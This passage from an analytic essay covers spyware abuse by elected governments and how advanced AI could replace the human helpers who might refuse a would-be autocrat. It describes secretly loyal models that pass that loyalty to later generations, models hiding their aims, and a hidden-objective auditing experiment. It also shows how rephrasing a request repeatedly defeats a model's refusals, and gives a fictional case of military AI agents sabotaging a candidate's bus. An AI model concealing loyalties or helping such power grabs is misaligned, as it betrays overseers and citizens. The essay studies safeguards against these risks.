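The known cases are a biased sample, because researchers can only count abuse that somebody detected. The European Parliament's *Investigation of alleged contraventions and maladministration in the application of Union law* (2023) allows a rough estimate of how common detected abuse is among buyers of spyware. It reports that NSO had sold its products to 22 agencies in at least 14 EU countries. It found illegitimate use of spyware in three of the customer countries it named (Poland, Hungary and Spain), or about a fifth of the 14. The Greek scandal involved a different company's product, so it is not counted here.

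If investigators caught every abuser, eleven countries had Pegasus and didn't misuse it. If they caught half, there were six abusers, and if they caught a quarter, there were twelve. Nobody knows which estimate is closest. Investigators look hardest where they already suspect something, and the Spanish cases might have stayed secret if Citizen Lab hadn't examined Catalan phones.

The countries that didn't misuse Pegasus spyware don't necessarily have principled leaders. Some probably have judges who ask which tool the police want to use, or intelligence officers who would refuse to target an opposition politician. A prime minister who decided not to spy on a rival would probably leave little evidence of that decision, just like a president who decides against packing a court.

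Misuse is easier to interpret if someone can trace it to the leader. In Poland the committee has traced responsibility as far as ministers. In Greece and Mexico the link to the head of government is unproven, and in Spain a judge approved some of the surveillance. So the record supports the conclusion that some elected governments, or agencies working for them, spied on rivals and critics when they had a good chance of hiding it, but it doesn't show that most would.

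Covert surveillance weakens one common kind of evidence for a leader's tolerance. In 2019 Poland's opposition could organise, hold rallies and run for every seat, and it won control of the Senate that October. An observer would have counted all of this in the government's favour, not knowing that the anti-corruption bureau had hacked the phone of the man running the opposition's campaign.

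## Elected leaders with advanced AI, and the safeguards proposed

Nearly every abuse of power described so far needed helpers. President Yoon couldn't clear South Korea's National Assembly without soldiers, Trump couldn't reverse an election without state officials, and someone in Warsaw had to read the messages Pegasus collected. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could do the helpers' work. A leader who could rely on AI instead would not have to worry about helpers refusing.

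The three researchers have in mind AI that outperforms the best human experts at planning, persuasion, weapons design and hacking, and robots that can replace soldiers. No country has such an army yet. They calculate that by 2030 an AI company could probably afford to run millions or even billions of copies of a human-level system, if the software were as efficient as a human brain. They also cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which mass production could cut to less than $1.

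### Doing without people who can refuse

Even dictators depend on soldiers to use force for them, officials to carry out their policies, and workers to produce the wealth they tax. Advanced AI could weaken this dependence in several ways.

A leader could have AI that is openly loyal to him. A president has to earn and keep the allegiance of human staff, but software can be built to obey one person. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army hurriedly buys robots during a confrontation with a rival power. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. This could happen without anyone plotting, because a president has ordinary reasons to want systems that obey him, and a crisis gives him a good argument for not waiting.

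AI could also have a hidden loyalty. Researchers have already trained models that conceal their aims until they can act on them, though such deception was still basic in early 2025. Forethought worries most about the head of an AI company, who could order the company's AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models could build the same loyalty into their successors, and an army could eventually buy one of them. An elected leader is less likely to be in a position to do this and could easily be the victim.

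A few people could also have AI that nobody else has. A company that has built an AI that is very good at hacking has good reason not to release it, but a president can demand access on national security grounds. He could then use it, with no equivalent available to his opponents, to look for loopholes in the constitution, plan his campaigns and find out whether the army's robots would obey an illegal order.

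In the earlier calculation, a plan fails if anyone refuses to take part. If it needs fifty people and each has a one in ten chance of refusing, it almost always fails. If obedient AI does the work of 45 of them, the chance of failure drops to 41 per cent, and the leader can probably fill the last five posts with close friends. For a leader who would tolerate his opponents anyway, the only effect is a greater temptation not to.

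#### Why heads of state in established democracies

Stable democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. That protection disappears if the soldiers are machines that obey one person. Forethought names heads of state alongside company executives and military officials because they already have the authority to ask for such machines. A president is often commander-in-chief, so he can legitimately insist that military systems follow his orders.

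Governments often have legal powers that they don't fully use because they lack the staff, so some of what looks like forbearance today may just reflect a shortage of inspectors. With cheap AI labour, a leader could investigate every tax return and permit in the opposition's strongholds without changing any law. He may not need an army to suppress opposition.

AI could also make a government less dependent on its citizens. Countries that rely on oil revenue often have unaccountable governments, partly because the money doesn't come from taxpayers, and Forethought suggests that taxes on AI companies could have a similar effect. The Brazilian audits offer slight support, since mayors who received larger federal transfers stole more and won re-election more often. Hadshar has described slower routes to concentrated power, in which extreme inequality leaves most people with little influence and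 the public loses its ability to understand what is happening. These routes don't require a coup, so there may never be a moment when citizens know they should resist.

### Reasons to doubt the argument

Governments may adopt AI too slowly for any of this to happen soon. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative but expect its effects to come only as fast as people and organisations change. They regard institutions as an important source of stability that needs serious reform. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, that in many fields people adopt AI decades after its invention, largely for safety reasons.

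This is a good argument against expecting a robot army next year, but it is weaker against a leader who wants to get rid of the slow organisations. A ministry of cautious lawyers won't hand its work to software in a month, but he can cite their caution as the reason to replace them. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) quotes a US official who was watching Elon Musk's cost-cutting team in early 2025 and thought its end goal was "replacing the human workforce with machines". That was one official's impression, and it doesn't show that the team achieved the goal. Still, a leader wouldn't have to automate everything. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest of the army from intervening.

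AI could also help the people who restrain leaders. Dahis and colleagues used a language model to read the Brazilian audit reports, and legislators or journalists could do the same with government contracts. A poor opposition party could get legal and strategic advice that once only a government could afford. If everybody has similar AI, incumbents may not gain the most. But AI can't read files that the government withholds, and exposing an abuse doesn't always stop it. Greek voters knew about the wiretapping of an opposition leader when they re-elected Kyriakos Mitsotakis in 2023.

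Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that a coalition of democracies should try to gain a clear lead in powerful AI, since autocracies might otherwise take the lead. If some government is going to have this technology first, he would prefer one that voters can remove. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he warned that even in democracies, AI tools could bypass the safeguards that keep an army or intelligence service from turning on its own citizens, because so few people are needed to operate them.

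Amodei's two points conflict in practice. A race with China is the kind of pressure that Forethought expects to produce rushed military systems with a badly designed chain of command. A lead for "the democracies" would also benefit whoever governs them at the time, which until April 2026 included Viktor Orbán.

### What would happen to each check

The checks on a leader depend on different people, so AI wouldn't weaken them all equally.

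| Check | Whose cooperation it needs | What AI could change | Could the leader remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | Voters, and the officials who run the count | Better-targeted persuasion and surveillance; loyal software in place of election staff | Rarely outright, but he can tilt the rules |
| Courts | A few judges, and officials who carry out their rulings | Faster discovery of legal loopholes; systems that ignore a ruling | Yes, if he controls appointments or has the votes to change the rules |
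| Legislature | A majority of members | Better tools for oversight, if members get them | By winning control of it, or by force |
| His own party | Ambitious colleagues, donors and activists | Less need for activists and advisers | Partly, by controlling nominations |
| Military refusal | Officers and soldiers | Robots in place of people who might refuse | Yes, if he decides whom the robots obey |
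| Civil service | Officials who can object, stall or leak | Software in place of those officials | Yes, where he can dismiss staff and choose the software |
| Press | Reporters, and sources inside the government | Fewer human sources, but faster analysis of documents | Not easily while the courts are independent |

AI threatens military refusal and the civil service most directly, because a leader could use it to replace soldiers and civil servants. He can't replace judges, legislators and voters this way, because their authority comes from outside his chain of command. But they still rely on subordinates to carry out their decisions. A court that orders a prisoner's release needs a guard to open the cell. If the guard is a machine that obeys only the president, the judge keeps her post and formal powers but can't get anyone released.

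The press would also suffer indirectly. Many scandals come out because an official tells a reporter, and software doesn't do that unless somebody designs it to. Forethought proposes designing AI systems to alert independent outsiders if anyone asks them to help with a coup.

The leader's party may be the most underrated restraint in the table. Pence and Raffensperger could resist Trump after the 2020 election because he needed people in their posts. AI could write a leader's speeches, run his campaign and draft his laws, but those posts would still exist, and some colleagues would still want his job. Parties should therefore lose less of their restraining power than armies do, at least where party members can still choose a different candidate.

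### AI that refuses unlawful orders

If AI takes over the work of officials and soldiers, it might also refuse unlawful orders, as they can. O'Keefe and colleagues use the term "AI henchmen" for AI agents that would serve their masters even when that means breaking the law. They propose a legal requirement that agents in high-stakes settings such as government obey core parts of constitutional and criminal law, so that they would be loyal only within the law.

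The law would treat the agent as a "legal actor", which could have duties without having rights. O'Keefe and colleagues would still let people sue or prosecute those who misuse AI. But immunity rules often protect officials and the state from such cases, so in government it matters more that the agent refuses illegal orders in the first place. In one of their fictional examples, a team of military AI agents hacks a candidate's self-driving campaign bus and steers it off a bridge, while imitating the coding style of foreign hackers. A soldier ordered to do this would have a duty to disobey.

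*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) distinguishes two reasons an agent might obey the law, which closely match enforced and internalized pluralism. An agent may comply to avoid being disabled or modified. Or it may have an "internal point of view", accepting the law as a standard for its own conduct, and so comply even without sanctions. If developers can reliably build the second kind of agent, they can give software a conviction that voters have no dependable way to find in politicians.

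Knowledge of the law probably won't be the main obstacle. In one test that O'Keefe and colleagues cite, GPT-4, a model from 2023, applied legal rules correctly 82 per cent of the time but recalled them only 59 per cent of the time. Models have improved greatly since then.

Many takeovers are legal, which makes them harder to guard against. An agent of this kind should have refused to help drag legislators out of the Assembly in Seoul. It would probably have helped Orbán draft a new constitution, since his majority entitled him to pass one. In El Salvador, it might have objected to preparing Bukele's campaign for a second consecutive term, but only until his new judges ruled that he could run. A leader who gains control of the court that interprets the constitution can thereby change what AI systems that defer to that court will refuse to do.

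An AI agent that didn't defer to the court would have to interpret the constitution itself, and few people would want that either. Forethought asks what an AI system should do in a crisis when authorities disagree about what is legal, but has no settled answer.

Existing laws may also be too narrow. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when a person does them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. For example, it may be harmless for an agency employee to look up one citizen's commercial data but harmful for the agency to use AI to look up everyone's.

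*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) argues that developers also cannot simply write the law into the software, because nobody can reduce a trained model's behaviour to fixed rules. Testers can only measure how often the model refuses, and a high rate may not be enough. If a model refuses an illegal request 99 times in 100 and each attempt is independent, a leader whose staff rephrase the request a hundred times has a 63 per cent chance of getting help at least once. A colonel given the same order a hundred times would remember the earlier ones and might tell somebody. Forethought therefore wants developers to keep records and look for patterns across many sessions.

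In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) want governments to verify that agents will obey the law "even when instructed not to" before giving them any power. But the government buys and runs its own software, so someone outside the executive has to check that the agents in a ministry are the ones that passed the test. Inspectors general would be natural candidates in the United States, but Trump has fired many of them. In *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe law-following AI as "plausibly desirable", and a much stronger claim would be hard to justify until someone solves the problem of verification.

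### Rules that developers publish

AI companies already write rules for their models, and O'Keefe and colleagues describe early versions of two such sets of rules. Anthropic's constitution for Claude favoured responses with the least connection to illegal activity. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, required them to comply with applicable laws.

Both companies have since rewritten these documents. The constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 goes beyond the law. It asks Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. OpenAI's revision of October 2026 is based on faithfulness to human intent, within limits the company sets and subject to human oversight.

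A rule against illegitimate power could cover a legal takeover like Hungary's, which a rule against lawbreaking would miss. But legitimacy is even harder to define than legality. For example, most experts in Bright Line Watch's survey considered the Supreme Court's Slaughter ruling on presidential dismissals a threat to democracy. A model that applied their view and refused to draft the dismissal letters would be overruling the court. Even many people who dislike Trump would object to a company's product doing that.

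The companies enforce these rules themselves and can change them. Publishing the rules helps a little, because outsiders notice when the text changes. But Anthropic wrote its constitution for its general-access models, and a ministry might be using a different kind of model. Forethought wants developers to show several independent parties the full rules for sensitive uses and to publish a redacted version.

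It also recommends writing limits into government contracts, which a government can't change by itself. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic has since shown the weakness of that idea, because the department could still punish the company for refusing to change the contract. A company that gave in quietly could leave its published rules unchanged while the government used a model that didn't follow them.

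### Looking for hidden loyalties

Testing a model for secret loyalties is much like identifying a staged democrat, because a model with such loyalties can behave perfectly whenever observation seems likely. But unlike political scientists, auditors can put a model through the same situation thousands of times, vary who gains from it, and examine the model's internal workings.

Auditors need extensive access to do this well. Forethought lists the model's internals, the training data, the code that produced both, and the history of changes to that code. It wants auditors to build on an experiment by Marks and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model and its training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. The hidden objective did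 not involve loyalty to a person, and a determined company head with better AI than the auditors could presumably hide an objective more carefully.

Companies can also make hidden loyalties harder to insert by having several people review every change to the training code and dividing the work between teams. They can record a digital fingerprint of a finished model and store it in several places, so that anyone who later alters the model leaves evidence. These precautions have to apply to the chief executive too, since Forethought considers senior insiders the biggest threat.

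*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force, a task force that Trump announced in October, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The audits could protect the country and the president from a company head with secret plans, but they offer much less protection from the president. The developers hire the auditors, and if the White House judges whether the auditors' work is adequate, it has no reason to ask whether a model is too obedient to the White House.

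### Several suppliers and limits on military robots

Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several independent developers, so that one disloyal supplier can't take over the whole force. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a one in ten chance that any given supplier has built in a hidden loyalty. With three suppliers, the chance that all of them have done so falls to 0.1 per cent, but the chance that at least one has rises to 27 per cent. Using several suppliers therefore helps if the other two thirds of the force would stop the disloyal third, but makes matters worse if a few battalions are enough to seize power. It also fails if all three suppliers used the same company's AI to design their systems.

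Using several suppliers protects a country more from a disloyal developer than from its own president, because the suppliers may all openly build what the commander-in-chief orders. Other proposals would restrict the president more directly. One would let each officer control only a small group of robots, so that a general would still need human subordinates. Another would require several people to approve any action by a large group of robots, and might also let a court veto unlawful orders.

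Forethought tentatively suggests a flat ban on fully autonomous weapons firing on a country's own citizens, so that only human soldiers could put down a domestic insurrection. This would preserve some of the hesitation that helped save South Korea's Assembly, but perhaps less than it seems. Yoon's commanders had orders to break down doors and carry people out, and a robot could do both without firing. The ban would therefore have to cover any use of force against citizens.

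Robots could also have an off-switch that works independently of the AI that controls them. The switch would not restrain the president if he held it, and if a judge or a committee of legislators held it, generals would worry that an enemy might steal it.

In most democracies the armed forces answer to the executive, so the legislature would have to impose these limits through military law and the defence budget. A legislature that the leader controls could lift them, but only by a vote, and a bill to let robots use force on citizens would be about as clear a warning to the public as cancelling an election. A simple ban is therefore more useful than a complicated approval procedure, which a government could weaken one exemption at a time.

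### Access for legislatures and courts

In the United States, the executive branch currently handles early access to new AI under a voluntary framework that the administration won't explain. Forethought wants information about dangerous capabilities to reach company employees, outside auditors, and both the executive and legislative branches, including legislators from every major party.

It matters a great deal who holds the right to information. If it belongs to the legislature as a whole, the majority can decide that the information isn't needed, whereas a right held by each major party stays with the opposition after it loses an election. Courts would need something similar, since a judge deciding whether a military system obeyed her order can't rely on the defence ministry's experts.

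Forethought would set access to AI according to what it can do. It would widely share AI that gives strategic advice, because a leader who alone had such an adviser would have a large advantage. Hacking tools would go first to the people who protect important systems. AI that can design weapons would stay with a few people supervised by several public bodies. Every extra person with access makes a leak to terrorists or foreign spies a little more likely, and a president could honestly cite that risk when refusing to share.

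The same tension affects plans to merge the leading AI companies into one national project. A single project might be easier to protect from spies and might face less pressure to cut corners. But it would leave nobody outside with the skill to check its work, and the government would depend on it for everything.

### The bills before Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several laws on frontier AI, none of which had passed by early December 2026. Hashim and colleagues compare three.

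| Bill | Main requirement | Who does the testing |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Models must meet government safety standards, and developers are liable for unintended actions that harm others | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Independent organisations |
| FRONTIER Act | An evaluation regime without binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |

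All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also let the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast a company's AI improves and require meaningful human oversight of its development. That could make it harder for a company head to replace the staff with obedient AI and pass hidden loyalties from one generation of models to the next.

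The bills protect the country from companies much better than they protect it from a president. The Commerce Department is part of the executive branch, and it has already used export controls against Anthropic during the company's dispute with the administration. A president with legal power to block releases could use it against a developer that refuses to drop limits on surveillance. The SAFE AI Act would give the commerce secretary emergency powers almost immediately, while most of its other measures would take 18 months to start.

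Its sponsors describe those powers as narrow. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) refers to "targeted emergency authority" against a "serious and immediate danger", and a government probably needs some way to stop a model that is attacking hospitals. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two congressmen introduced in July, has the same purpose. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow them down or shut them off (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026), and it would let the government order a shutdown (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). The safety of such a power depends on who can challenge the order and how quickly.

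An independent commission used to be the standard protection against a politicised regulator, but it no longer works well since the Slaughter ruling. The better protection in these bills comes from people the president can't fire. None of the three bills overrides stronger state laws, so states could enforce their own rules even if the Commerce Department stopped enforcing federal ones. However, the Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the original FRONTIER Act aimed for uniform national standards. The SAFE AI Act's liability rules should also let injured people sue without asking a regulator.

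In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Schiff (2026), who sponsored the MONITOR Act, calls for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies. He was writing about independence from the companies. To notice a model built to serve a president, monitors would also have to be independent of the White House, for instance by reporting to both parties in Congress.

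### Could a leader remove the safeguards?

Forethought concedes that a powerful leader might remove many of its safeguards on the way to seizing power, but gives several reasons to build them anyway. Some can't be removed without another party's consent. Others will be harder to attack if they have few drawbacks, since a president can't easily blame them for slowing down the army. And many leaders may be opportunists who would seize power only if they had an easy chance.

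The last reason fits the record of elected leaders best. Orbán and Bukele went much further once they had two thirds of the seats, and the Brazilian mayors stole more when there was more to steal. So a safeguard that keeps a leader from finding himself with an obedient army could prevent a lot of harm, even if a determined plotter could defeat it. It would do little to stop someone like Yoon, whose government began planning martial law months in advance.

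Forethought also hopes that people will agree to limits before they know who will benefit from breaking them. Helmke and colleagues' account of forbearance partly supports this, since parties restrain themselves when each expects the other to govern soon. American politicians are roughly in that position now. Democrats will control Congress from January, but a law limiting the president's use of AI needs his signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Trump has little reason to sign one that binds him immediately. He and his party might accept one that takes effect in January 2029, because nobody knows who will be president then.
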